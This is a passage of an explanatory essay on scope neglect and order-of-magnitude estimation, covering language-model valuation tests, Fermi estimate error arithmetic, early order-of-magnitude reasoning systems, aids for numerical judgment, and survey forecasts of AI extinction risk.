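Direct tests of scope neglect in current models seem to be scarce, especially tests that vary the number of people or animals over several orders of magnitude. In an early, informal test, GPT-3.5 was asked how much of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that took up one working day a week for each affected employee. The model gave the same answer whenever the problem affected more than 25 percent of the workforce. When all the questions were in one chat, its answers varied with the share affected. The test was rough and the model is now several generations old, but the effect of seeing the cases together fits the later results for ratings.

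The closest recent test is Alexander and Kling's (2026) *Validity Without Ground Truth*, which gave six models a survey that researchers had used to find out what American households would pay for cleaner rivers and lakes. Each model advised a family of four on whether to vote for a plan that would raise the family's taxes for five years. Alexander and Kling varied the annual tax from $20 to $3,000 and estimated willingness to pay from how often the model recommended a yes vote.

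Older models often failed basic checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at a cost of $3,000 a year to a household with an income of $75,000. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued improving a whole region less than improving only the local watershed inside it.

The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison the researchers could score. But the test required only that willingness to pay (WTP) not fall when the area grew, so a model could pass by giving the same amount for the local watershed and for the region, which was about 25 times as large. The table shows the estimates for improving water quality by one level, at an income of $75,000. The elasticities are calculated from the two dollar amounts.

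| Respondent | Local watershed | Whole region | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| People in the original survey | $316 | $300 | −0.02 |

A model can therefore pass this scope test with an elasticity almost as low as the one in the bird study. For another kind of improvement, Sonnet 5's estimate was lower for the region ($1,058) than for the local watershed ($1,220), although the difference was not statistically significant.

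A family may reasonably care most about the water near its home, so a low elasticity isn't clearly a mistake. But Sonnet 5 also valued the same improvement in one distant watershed of the same size at $462. Extending the improvement from the local watershed to the whole region, which adds the equivalent of 24 more watersheds, raised the model's estimate by only $308, or about $13 for each one added. A limited budget and diminishing value could explain some of the difference between $462 and $13. Alexander and Kling stress that passing their tests shows only that a model's answers are coherent.

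*Utility Engineering* (2025) by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used choices between pairs of outcomes to estimate how much models value different goods. It is best known for its exchange rates, such as GPT-4o trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. These rates show whether a model values people from different countries equally, not whether it values 1,000 lives 1,000 times as much as one.

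The researchers also fitted curves in which value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that each additional life adds less value. These curves alone don't show that a model cares less about each life as the number grows, because the method infers differences in value from how consistently the model prefers one outcome to another. A model that valued every life equally but confused 1,000 with 1,100 as easily as 10 with 11 would produce the same logarithmic curve.

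## How to estimate by tracking powers of ten

A thousandfold difference is hard to show on a scale from 0 to 100, but powers of ten make it plain. A Fermi estimate that uses them has six steps:

1. Decide exactly what to estimate and in what units, such as births per day worldwide.
2. Split it into factors that are easier to guess, and check that their units combine to give the right units for the answer.
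3. Write each factor as a power of ten, and give the exponent a range, such as 1.9 ± 0.1. The range here is one standard deviation, so the true exponent should fall inside it about two thirds of the time.
4. Add the exponents of factors that multiply, and subtract those of factors that divide.
5. Square the ranges, add the squares and take the square root. If the errors are independent, this is the range for the answer.
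6. Compare the answer with a known quantity, or with a bound or second estimate that relies on different information.

To find a range for step 3, we can choose a low and a high value so that we are 95 percent sure the true value lies between them, then divide the number of orders of magnitude between them by four. If our ranges tend to be too narrow, as language models' ranges do, it helps to widen the result.

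### Births per day

If a population's size and life expectancy stay constant, births replace the whole population once per lifetime, so dividing the number of people by the average lifespan in years gives the births per year. Dividing that by 365 gives the births per day. The world's population is growing, so the estimate below also includes a factor of 1, with its own range, to allow for the error in treating it as constant.

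| Factor | Value | Exponent | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive | 8.2 billion | 9.91 | ± 0.01 |
| Average lifespan in years (divide) | 73 | 1.86 | ± 0.02 |
| Days in a year (divide) | 365 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Allowance for a changing population | 1 | 0 | ± 0.15 |
| Births per day | about 310,000 | 5.49 | ± 0.15 |

A range of 0.15 is a factor of 1.4 in either direction, or roughly 220,000 to 440,000 births. Nearly all of this range comes from the allowance, which is a guess.

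In *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) use United Nations figures to put births in 2025 at 132 million, or 362,000 a day. The estimate is 15 percent below their figure, an error of −0.07 orders of magnitude.

The gap comes from assuming a constant population, in which births equal deaths. Only 63 million people died in 2025, fewer than were born. INED's *All countries*, a table from France's institute for demographic research, gives projections for 2026 of 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people. With a life expectancy of 73.8 years, the formula gives 1,000 / 73.8 = 13.6 for both. Births outnumber deaths because past growth has left the world with many people of childbearing age and relatively few old people. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that this momentum will be the main driver of population growth until mid-century.

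More precise inputs don't help. With INED's population of 8.30 billion and life expectancy of 73.8 years, the answer is still about 308,000. The formula is also much worse for deaths, which it overstates by a factor of 1.8.

A second estimate can avoid the assumption altogether. Nearly 2 billion women are between 15 and 49, according to the United Nations, and INED gives an average of 2.23 children per woman. If women have those children at an even rate over 35 years, the number of births per day is

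2,000,000,000 × 2.23 / (35 × 365) ≈ 350,000

This is within 4 percent of the official figure. The two estimates share only the number of days in a year, so their rough agreement is good evidence that neither contains a large mistake.

A loose bound is a much weaker check. *Estimates and Fermi Calculations*, part of an OpenStax physics textbook, estimates the mass of the oceans at about 10²¹ kg and notes that this falls between the masses of the atmosphere (10¹⁹ kg) and the Earth (10²⁵ kg). An estimate 1,000 times too high would also have passed.

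### Choosing a value between two bounds

Sometimes we know only a lower and an upper bound for a quantity. OpenStax gives the example of a moose, which must weigh more than a person (about 10² kg) and less than a car (about 10³ kg). OpenStax estimates the moose's mass by multiplying the two bounds and taking the square root, which gives 10²·⁵, or about 300 kg. This is the geometric mean, and its exponent is halfway between the exponents of the bounds.

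Suppose the truth lies between a and b, and we guess g. The guess could be too high by a factor of up to g/a, or too low by a factor of up to b/g. Raising g makes the first factor larger and the second smaller, so the worst case is mildest when they are equal:

g/a = b/g, so g = √(ab)

*The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021) estimates the population of Chile by taking the geometric mean of two bounds, 1 million and 100 million, which gives 10 million. If the bounds are right, that guess is off by at most a factor of ten. The ordinary average, 50.5 million, could be about 50 times too high.

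The choice matters much less when guesses are close together. The essay combines that 10 million with four friends' guesses of 20, 20, 30 and 35 million. The geometric mean of all five is 21 million and the ordinary average is 23 million, while the actual population is about 18 million.

If the truth is probably closer to one bound, we can move the exponent toward it. OpenStax suggests raising the estimate by "an order or two of magnitude" in such cases, but even one order would raise the moose estimate to 3,000 kg, three times the upper bound. Raising the exponent from 2.5 to 2.7 gives a more sensible 500 kg.

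### How errors combine

When an estimate is a product of n factors, the error in its exponent is the sum of the errors in theirs:

E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, plus twice the covariance of each pair. Independent errors have zero covariance, so if each of the n errors has a standard deviation of s, their sum E has a variance of ns² and a standard deviation of s√n.

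For example, suppose an estimate has six factors, each uncertain by a factor of three. Then s is log 3 = 0.48, and the product has a standard deviation of 0.48 × √6 = 1.17, or about 1.2 OOMs, which is a factor of 15. If all six factors were three times too high, the product would be 729 times too high, but independent errors rarely all go in the same direction.

Because the ranges are squared before they are added, the largest one contributes most to the combined range. If one factor has a range of 1 OOM and three others have ranges of 0.3 OOM each, the combined range is 1.13 OOM. Learning the other three factors exactly would reduce it only to 1 OOM, while halving the largest range would reduce it to 0.72 OOM.

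The same rule helps us decide whether to split a quantity. The direct bounds on Chile's population are 2 OOMs apart, and the square of that width is 4. We could instead guess that Chile has 5 to 30 regions, with 500,000 to 5 million people in each. These ranges are 0.78 and 1 OOM wide, and the squares of their widths add up to 1.6, so splitting should help. Multiplying the geometric means of the two ranges gives 19 million people, which is very close to the actual population. That was partly luck, because the guess for the number of regions was too low and the guess for people per region was too high. Splitting makes an estimate worse when the factors are harder to guess than the whole, which may be why small language models did worse when they had to list factors for a calculator.

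### When factors share an error

The square-root rule fails if the same mistake affects several factors. Someone who is optimistic about a project might overstate each of the six factors in its expected benefit by 50 percent. Together, these errors would make the estimate 1.5⁶, or about 11, times too high.

To see how quickly this grows, split each factor's error into a part c that all the factors share and a part uᵢ that is independent:

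E = nc + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

If c has a standard deviation of t and each uᵢ has a standard deviation of s, the variance of E is n²t² + ns². The shared part of the error grows with n, and the independent part grows only with √n. Multiplying factors therefore enlarges a shared error, whereas averaging repeated guesses leaves it unchanged. Suppose the six factors are still uncertain by a factor of three each, but half of that variance is shared. The standard deviation of the product then rises from 1.17 to 2.19 OOMs, or from a factor of 15 to about 150.

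Multiplying by the same estimate twice doubles its error in OOM. To find the area of the oceans, OpenStax rounds the Earth's diameter to 10⁷ meters, which is about 0.10 OOM too low. The formula for the area squares the diameter, so the area is about 0.21 OOM too low. If the same estimate appears in both the top and the bottom of a fraction, its error cancels.

### When the mean is far above the median

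The geometric mean of two bounds is best thought of as a guess at the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean can be far higher. The product of many independent factors tends toward a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm is normally distributed. If ln X has mean m and standard deviation σ, the median of X is exp(m). The mean is the average of exp(y) over that normal distribution:

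mean = ∫ exp(y) × exp(−(y − m)²/2σ²) dy / (σ√(2π))

The exponents add up to y − (y − m)²/2σ², and completing the square turns this into

m + σ²/2 − (y − m − σ²)²/2σ²

The last term gives a normal curve centered on m + σ², whose total area is 1. That leaves

mean = exp(m + σ²/2)

so the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median. One order of magnitude is 2.303 in natural logarithms, so for a standard deviation of one OOM the ratio is exp(2.65), or about 14.

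| Standard deviation | Mean divided by median | Chance that the truth exceeds the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM | 1.9 | 28% |
| 1 OOM | 14 | 12% |
| 1.17 OOMs (the six factors) | 37 | 9% |
| 2 OOMs | 40,000 | 1% |

The median is the better estimate of how large something probably is, but an expected-value calculation needs the mean. If six factors give a median of 1,000 deaths and the lognormal curve is right, the expected number is about 37,000.

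That condition matters because much of the mean comes from very unlikely values. The shifted curve in the derivation is centered on m + σ², so half of the mean comes from values above exp(m + σ²). For a standard deviation of one OOM, those values are more than 200 times the median and have a total probability of about 1 percent. If the quantity can't be that large, for example because it would exceed the world's population, the mean is about half of what the formula gives. People who choose a range by thinking about ordinary cases have probably given little thought to such extreme values.

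### The Drake equation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, as a product of seven factors:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, and the fraction of the resulting civilizations that we could detect. L is the number of years such a civilization lasts. People usually guess a single number for each factor and often conclude that the galaxy should contain many civilizations.

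*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a made-up example to show the problem with multiplying single estimates. The chance that a civilization arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion, or an expected 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when the researchers repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range and multiplied the results, the galaxy was empty 21 percent of the time.

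The single guesses gave the correct mean of 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. But the median is only about 9, and roughly a quarter of the draws give an expected number below 1.

The real factors are much more uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues gave most of them ranges of one to three orders of magnitude, and gave L a range of eight, from 100 years to 10 billion years. For the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet, they used a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N was 27 million, but the median was 0.32, and N was below 1 in 52 percent of the draws. An empty galaxy should therefore not be very surprising, despite the high mean.

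Using the middle of each range doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying the medians of the seven factors gives about 2,000, over 6,000 times the true median. This happens because the range for the fraction of planets with life is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, since it stops at 1 but has no lower limit. When a factor has a range like this, drawing values at random is much safer than adding exponents.

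The figure of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgment, and some readers will find it too large. Sandberg and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use it, drawing each factor at random from published estimates. The median of N rose to 100, but N was still below 1 in 30 percent of the draws. This method measures uncertainty by how much experts disagree, so it would underestimate the uncertainty if the experts influenced one another. Both methods treat the factors as independent, although the researchers found that two plausible kinds of correlation made only a modest difference.

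### Early AI systems and the word "negligible"

Engineers often simplify a problem by ignoring anything too small to matter. In the 1980s, AI researchers tried to write rules that would let a computer do the same. Olivier Raiman's 1986 system, FOG, had about 30 rules for reasoning about whether one quantity is negligible compared with another, close to it, or comparable to it. For example, if A is close to B and B is negligible compared with C, then A is negligible compared with C.

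The program DEDALE used FOG to find faults in electronic circuits. During that work, Dague found that some of FOG's rules could lead to errors in real cases even though they were formally valid (*Order of Magnitude Revisited*, 1988). The rules are valid if "negligible" means infinitely smaller and "close" means infinitely close, but in practice these words have to mean something finite. If "close" means within 10 percent, then 90 is close to 100 and 81 is close to 90. After seven such steps we reach 48, which the rules still treat as close to 100.

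In *Reasoning with Orders of Magnitude and Approximate Relations*, Mavrovouniotis and Stephanopoulos (1987) proposed a system of seven relations, from "much smaller" to "much larger". In *Using interval algebras to model order of magnitude reasoning*, Parsons explains that one number sets the boundaries between them. If that number is 0.1, A is slightly smaller than B when A is 91 to 100 percent of B, and moderately smaller when A is 10 to 91 percent of B.

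The system can chain comparisons in two ways. Suppose A is slightly smaller than B, and B is slightly smaller than C. Under the strict interpretation, A could be as little as 83 percent of C, so the system can infer only that A is slightly or moderately smaller than C, and its conclusions become vaguer with every step. Under the heuristic interpretation, it infers that A is slightly smaller than C and returns to the original range for "slightly smaller" before the next step. Parsons compares the heuristic interpretation to the way people chain rough inferences without tracking the uncertainty.

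Even a single step of rough reasoning can produce a large error. Dague (1993), in *Numeric Reasoning with Relative Orders of Magnitude*, analyzed a heat exchanger, in which a hot stream warms a cold one. "Negligible" meant at most 10 percent, and "comparable" allowed one quantity to be up to five times the other. The temperature gap between the streams at one end was negligible compared with how much the hot stream cooled, and the gap at the other end was comparable to the first gap. Under the rules, the second gap therefore counted as negligible too, but it could be as much as 5 × 10 = 50 percent of the cooling. Only one of the rules' five conclusions was numerically correct.

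Dague solved this by attaching a number to every relation and recalculating it at each step. If A is within 10 percent of B and B is within 10 percent of C, then A is within 19 percent of C, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Multiplying the ratios is the same as adding the two errors on a logarithmic scale. The conclusions are always correct, but the ranges can be wider than necessary.

*Order of Magnitude Reasoning using Logarithms* (Nayak, 1993) described NAPIER, a program that worked directly with exponents, rounded down to whole numbers. It could determine when a simplification was safe. For example, a chemist calculating a solution's acidity can ignore the hydroxide ions if the acid's concentration is around 10⁻⁵, because the acid's own ions outnumber them by at least 10,000 to 1. The program showed that this simplification fails at concentrations around 10⁻⁸.

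Rounding exponents to whole numbers loses a lot of information. For example, 2 × 3 and 5 × 6 both multiply two numbers between 1 and 10, but the first product is 6 and the second is 30. Each multiplication can therefore widen the range of possible answers by an order of magnitude, and the product of six such numbers could be anything from 1 to a million. But if each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, the product has a standard deviation of only 0.7 orders of magnitude. Because the full range includes very unlikely cases, it is usually more informative to keep a decimal place in the exponent and combine the errors statistically.

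Addition can cause errors in any of these systems. In NAPIER, adding a smaller order of magnitude to a larger one leaves the larger one unchanged. This is usually a good approximation, but it fails when many small amounts add up to a large one. For example, if "negligible" means at most 10 percent of a budget, ten negligible costs can use up the whole budget.

### What the method cannot do

The range at the end of an estimate covers only the factors the estimator included. If they forget that only 1 in 100 of the people a program reaches will benefit, their answer will be 100 times too high, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake. Comparing the answer with a separate estimate might, but only if that estimate includes the missing factor.

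Careful arithmetic also can't correct a wrong model. The formula for births is off by only 15 percent for the world, but by INED's figures it is off by much more for individual continents. In Africa, where the population is growing quickly, it gives 15.5 births per 1,000 people, but the projected rate is 30.0. In Europe, where deaths outnumber births, it gives 12.6, but the projected rate is 8.3. The world estimate is close partly because errors like these offset each other.

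The method also can't settle a choice between options when their difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Suppose the median estimates for two programs are 1,000 and 3,200 lives saved, a difference of 0.5 OOM, and each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.4 OOMs, so the chance that the second program saves more lives is only 64 percent. Uncertainty from factors that the programs share cancels in the comparison, so if the independent errors have a standard deviation of only 0.3 OOM, the chance rises to 88 percent.

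## Which aids make judgments respond more to size

A careful estimate is of little use if its reader barely responds to the number. Researchers have tried to strengthen readers' responses by showing options together, doing some of the arithmetic for them, restating large numbers and adding pictures. Psychologists' earlier laboratory results have not replicated consistently, but some newer experiments are larger and closer to real decisions.

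### Comparing programs and calculating the cost per person

Toma and Bell tested two aids on the federal employees and then on 500 members of the American public. Participants picked each program's highest acceptable cost from a list that ran from "less than $1,000" to $1 billion. Everyone judged some programs without help and others with each aid, in random order.

The side-by-side display always showed the strongest version of a program next to a weaker one. The weaker version reached fewer people, had a shorter effect, or changed only an intermediate result, such as clicks on an advertisement for a health group.

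The calculator showed the annual cost per person helped next to each possible total cost. If a program produces 1,000 person-years of benefit, a total cost of $1 million comes to $1,000 per person-year. For a version with 1,000 times the impact, the same $1 million comes to $1 per person-year. Participants could have worked out these figures from the description, so the calculator gave them no new facts.

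| Participants | Aid | Elasticity | Response to 10 times the impact | Response to 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees | None | 0.33 | × 2.1 | × 10 |
| Federal employees | Calculator | 0.53 | × 3.4 | × 39 |
| Federal employees | Side by side | 0.59 | × 3.9 | × 59 |
| Public | None | 0.21 | × 1.6 | × 4 |
| Public | Calculator | 0.38 | × 2.4 | × 14 |
| Public | Side by side | 0.46 | × 2.9 | × 24 |
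| Public | Both together | 0.60 | × 4.0 | × 63 |

When Toma and Bell pooled the two aids in a separate regression, the aids raised the elasticity by 0.20 among employees, to 0.53, and by 0.21 among the public, to 0.42. Among employees, the difference between the side-by-side display and the calculator could easily be due to chance.

The aids probably combined well because they helped with different things. In the public sample, the side-by-side display clearly increased sensitivity to the number of people reached and to how long the effect lasted. The calculator clearly increased sensitivity to duration and to whether the program changed the final outcome or only an intermediate one. Without an aid, the public almost ignored that last distinction, with an elasticity of 0.08. At that elasticity, multiplying a program's impact by 100 raises the value people place on it by less than 50 percent.

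Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value people put on weak programs. Valuations of the strongest programs hardly changed. This suggests that people who see a weak program by itself don't realize how little it achieves.

The side-by-side result may overstate how much people responded to the size of the difference. Employees clearly noticed which program was stronger, but they were much less good at distinguishing programs that were 10, 100 and 1,000 times weaker. Suppose someone always values the weaker program at a tenth of the stronger one, whatever the gap, and sees the three gaps equally often. A straight line fitted to their answers would have a slope of about 0.4, even though they ignored how much weaker the program was.

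The calculator is a cleaner test of whether arithmetic is the obstacle. Someone who would pay a fixed price per person-year could read the answer off the screen, and their elasticity would be 1. The employees' elasticity was only 0.53, which means they would pay about 26 times as much per person-year for the weakest version of a program as for the strongest. Difficulty with multiplication can't explain the remaining shortfall, although people may still have been unsure what a year of benefit is worth.

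Preferences don't seem to explain all of this insensitivity either. Toma and Bell asked another 250 people how much the value of a program should change when its impact rises tenfold. The median and most common answer was tenfold. People also expected others to respond almost that strongly, and fewer than 10 percent predicted an elasticity as low as those actually measured. The question does make tenfold the obvious answer, since it mentions a tenfold increase and asks for a factor. Still, it is hard to attribute an elasticity of 0.21 to a principle that most people reject once someone states it.

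Employees who had already seen the calculator or the side-by-side display were no more sensitive to size when they went back to judging a program unaided, and the same was true of the larger public sample. Toma and Bell therefore recommend including the aids in the documents policymakers read, and deciding on several programs at the same meeting.

Real funding decisions could be more or less sensitive than these. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* points out that policymakers usually take longer to decide, so the experiment measured something closer to a first impression. But many of the employees knew researchers had invited them because they worked with evidence, and real descriptions rarely state a program's impact so clearly.

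### Answering the extreme cases first

Enke and colleagues made a different kind of comparison in two of their experiments. In one, people chose how much to save at various interest rates. In the other, people divided practice time between two horses according to each horse's importance and could earn a bonus for finding the best division.

Before the first round, one group said what they would do at the lowest and highest values in the experiment, and those two answers appeared on the screen during every real decision. According to the preregistration, *Additional Information*, each task had 100 people in this group and 100 in a control group that made the decisions without this comparison.

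The comparison made people significantly more sensitive when they divided time between the horses, but not when they chose how much to save. The time task has a correct answer, so greater sensitivity there meant better decisions and did not just reflect a wish to look consistent.

The extreme cases may have helped more with the horse question than with the saving question. If only one horse matters, people can easily see that they should spend all the time on it, and this gives them a reliable reference point. Someone who doesn't know how much to save at an interest rate of 3 percent may be no surer at a very high rate. With 100 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on saving. Enke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by their coauthor Jeffrey Yang, in which people first said how they would invest under many different expected returns. Their investments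 then responded much more to the returns they actually expected. Two reference points may be too few when neither has an obvious answer.

### Restating large numbers

Comparisons can also help people who see only one number. *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) tested short sentences that restate a number as a ratio, a rank or an amount in another unit. For example, $330 billion is about $1,000 for each person in the United States. In three randomized experiments with more than 3,200 people, these sentences helped readers remember numbers they had read, estimate numbers they had not read, and notice when a number had been altered. All three tasks have correct answers, so the sentences evidently made people's beliefs about size more accurate.

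The improvement can last. In an experiment by Riederer and colleagues, people who saw the areas and populations of countries compared with those of US states still understood the figures better up to six weeks later, as described in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023). They had learned particular facts, such as California's area being about 100 million acres, which is probably easier than learning a general habit of weighing impact.

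Cao and colleagues compared three automatic methods of choosing a comparison for a number. For a $100 million cut to the US military budget, one method gave about 30 cents per American, another gave the price of a high-end private jet, and the third, which tailored the comparison to the article, gave 0.01 percent of the military budget. People playing the role of a news editor liked the per-person and tailored comparisons about equally, and preferred both to comparisons like the jet, which online workers had suggested. They chose what they thought would help readers, but the experiment didn't test whether it did.

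Spending $100 million sounds trivial when described as thirty cents per American and extravagant when described as the price of a private jet. A single comparison can therefore raise or lower a judgment without making it more sensitive to size. To see how two amounts differ, readers need both in the same unit. Dividing two budgets by the same population does this and preserves their ratio.

Boyce-Jacino and colleagues tested whether per-person figures help because people know what a few dollars will buy. They repeated their ranking task with prices in "capitol domes", a unit that nobody uses, equal to the $20 million estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. A $1 billion program therefore cost 50 domes. People who saw prices in domes put 19.9 of the 28 pairs of programs in the right order, compared with 18.3 for people who saw dollars. Using domes removed about a sixth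 of the errors, slightly more than using per-person figures had.

Restatement can therefore work without familiarity. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues conclude that smaller numbers are easier to tell apart. The new unit may instead have helped by removing the words "million" and "billion", which many people treat as neighboring steps. An experiment that kept every price in millions could separate these explanations. Either one explains part of the benefit that the shrinkage account attributes to people's better knowledge of small sums.

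The effect on choices was also modest. In another experiment, about 400 people chose which of two programs to fund, and half of the pairs differed only in price. People picked the cheaper program 69 percent of the time when they saw costs per person and 63 percent when they saw national totals. They could compare the two prices directly in both conditions, so restating costs per person can help even when options are side by side.

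A new unit helps most when it is proportional to what people care about. Cao and colleagues cite work by Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, who found that people made better decisions about fuel efficiency when they saw gallons per 100 miles instead of miles per gallon. Doubling from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 5 gallons every 100 miles, while doubling from 25 to 50 saves only 2, even though the second increase is larger in miles per gallon.

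Restating a fact can also change which question people answer. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* uses the example of the richest 10 percent of Americans, who own about three times as much as everyone else combined. Because the rest of the population is nine times as large, the average person in the richest group has 27 times as much as the average person outside it. Participants who saw the averages supported redistribution significantly more. This restatement changes the ratio from 3 to 27, whereas dividing two budgets by the same population leaves their ratio unchanged. Both ratios are correct, so the stronger response is an improvement only if wealth per person is the relevant measure.

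Rounding numbers can also help. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) gave people news stories with either precise or rounded figures. Those who read the rounded figures later came closer to the precise values than those who had read the precise ones. An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of two loses no meaningful precision when rounded, and readers may remember it better.

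People can also give numbers too much weight. Chang et al. (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, argue that people give more weight to numerical information because they find it easier to compare. Toma and Bell may have found a similar problem. Their aids seemed to increase employees' sensitivity to an effect's duration more for programs where duration mattered less, though this result was not statistically significant. A calculator that covers only a program's measurable benefits could therefore make decisions worse even if it makes them more sensitive to size.

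### Pictures and logarithmic graphs

Some economists think people respond weakly to size in contingent valuation surveys because a written description gives them little idea of what they are valuing. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) tested a richer presentation. Participants viewed the Amazon rainforest for nine minutes, either through a virtual reality headset or in a video on a tablet. For headset users, the researcher also heated the room to 32°C, raised the humidity to 70 percent and added the smell of rain on soil. At the end, a satellite view showed the areas that two programs would protect, 20 percent and 50 percent of the forest.

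The elasticity of willingness to pay was 0.59 with the headset and 0.58 with the video, so people offered about 1.7 times as much to protect 2.5 times the area. The heat and the headset evidently didn't make offers more responsive to area than the video did. Chung concludes that video is better for most surveys because it costs much less.

The experiment doesn't show that video is better than text, because no group read a written description alone. Each participant also saw both programs, and comparing them could explain much of the sensitivity. Chung describes an earlier study of coastal erosion in New Zealand in which researchers compared videos of a virtual coast with text and still pictures. The videos made people slightly more sensitive to how much of the dunes a program would restore, but not to the length of a seawall. Chung suggests that differences in the seawall were harder to see.

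Graphs with a logarithmic scale can show several orders of magnitude at once, but many people misread them. Alessandro Romano and colleagues found in 2020 that readers had trouble with logarithmic graphs of COVID-19. Suppose total cases rise from 1,000 to 2,000 in one week and from 10,000 to 15,000 in a later week. The line climbs 0.30 of the distance between one power of ten and the next in the first week and only 0.18 in the later week, although the later week adds five times as many cases. The flatter line correctly shows that the growth rate has fallen, but someone planning hospital beds needs to know the number of new patients.

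The same mistake could affect estimates written as powers of ten. A reader who responds to the exponents in 10³ and 10⁶ deaths, 3 and 6, will treat a thousandfold difference as a twofold one. Exponents are useful for calculation, but giving readers the amounts written out in full as well is probably safer.

### Rounding probabilities into categories

Organizations that assess risks often use words instead of numbers, partly to avoid seeming more precise than they are. When US intelligence analysts call an event "very unlikely", for example, they mean its probability is between 5 and 20 percent, so the same phrase can describe probabilities that differ by up to a factor of four.

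The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* reports that researchers in the Good Judgment Project, a four-year forecasting experiment about world events, tested how such categories affect accuracy. They rounded forecasters' exact probabilities to match the categories and found that the rounded forecasts were significantly less accurate than the originals.

Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, which shows that the forecasters' finer distinctions contained real information. If they had chosen between 7 and 12 percent more or less at random, replacing both with the same number would have removed only noise. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, but rounding reduced accuracy at every skill level, and the benefit of exact numbers didn't depend on mathematical ability or training in probability.

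The gains from precision were largest for very small probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman, one of the researchers, gives the example of telling a 5 percent chance from a 2 percent chance, a difference of 0.4 orders of magnitude. We can't assume from this that forecasters can also tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000,000.

Forecasting scores are a poor way to find out. A common one is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with probability p and a forecast of q, the expected score is

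p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

so a wrong forecast adds only (p − q)² to the penalty. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to an event whose real chance is 1 in 1,000,000 is wrong by four orders of magnitude, but adds just 0.0001. Other scores punish such errors more, but any score would need a huge number of questions, since events with a 1 in 10,000 chance come true only about once in every 10,000 questions.

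### How far the tests reach

The clearest evidence that an aid can correct beliefs about size comes from tasks with right answers, such as ranking programs by cost or noticing an altered number. For valuations, it is harder to tell whether people understood the size better or just had a new number to respond to. When Toma and Bell asked employees at the end, 46 percent said the calculator had made them more certain of their answers and 13 percent said less certain. Members of the public also said that the aids had helped, but the certainty they reported after each decision didn't rise, so their answers are weak evidence that the aids removed their doubts about what a program was worth.

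People differ widely in how much help they need. In Toma and Bell's study, the most sensitive quarter of employees responded almost in proportion to impact, while the least sensitive quarter hardly responded to it. Some of this gap is an artifact, because each person's sensitivity was estimated from only six answers, and sorting people by such estimates would separate the groups even if everyone were equally sensitive. But members of the public who scored higher on a short test of numerical skill were more sensitive, so at least some of the difference is real.

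None of these tests covers more than about three orders of magnitude. The federal programs and the household budget figures each spanned a factor of 1,000, the COVID-19 relief payments a factor of 20, and the rainforest areas a factor of 2.5. Cao and colleagues collected comparisons for amounts from $1 to $1 trillion, but did not test whether readers responded in proportion across that range.

If the elasticity of 0.60 with both aids held over six orders of magnitude, people would value a millionfold larger impact about 4,000 times as much. That estimate may be too high, because the side-by-side results suggest that people mostly notice which option is larger. If so, they might respond to a millionfold difference much as they do to a thousandfold one. The calculator would replace a very large number with a very small one, which people would still have to judge. At a total cost of $1 million,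 a program with 1,000 person-years of benefit costs $1,000 per person-year, and one with a million times the impact costs a tenth of a cent per person-year.

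## Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe

In one survey, researchers used two different ways of asking a sample of college graduates to estimate the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the two estimates differed by a factor of 600,000.

### The 2022 tournament

The survey was part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the 169 participants were either experts in dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Both groups estimated the chances of many disasters, debated them in teams, and could earn bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting one another's forecasts.

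*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

Estimates varied even more within each group than between the groups. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

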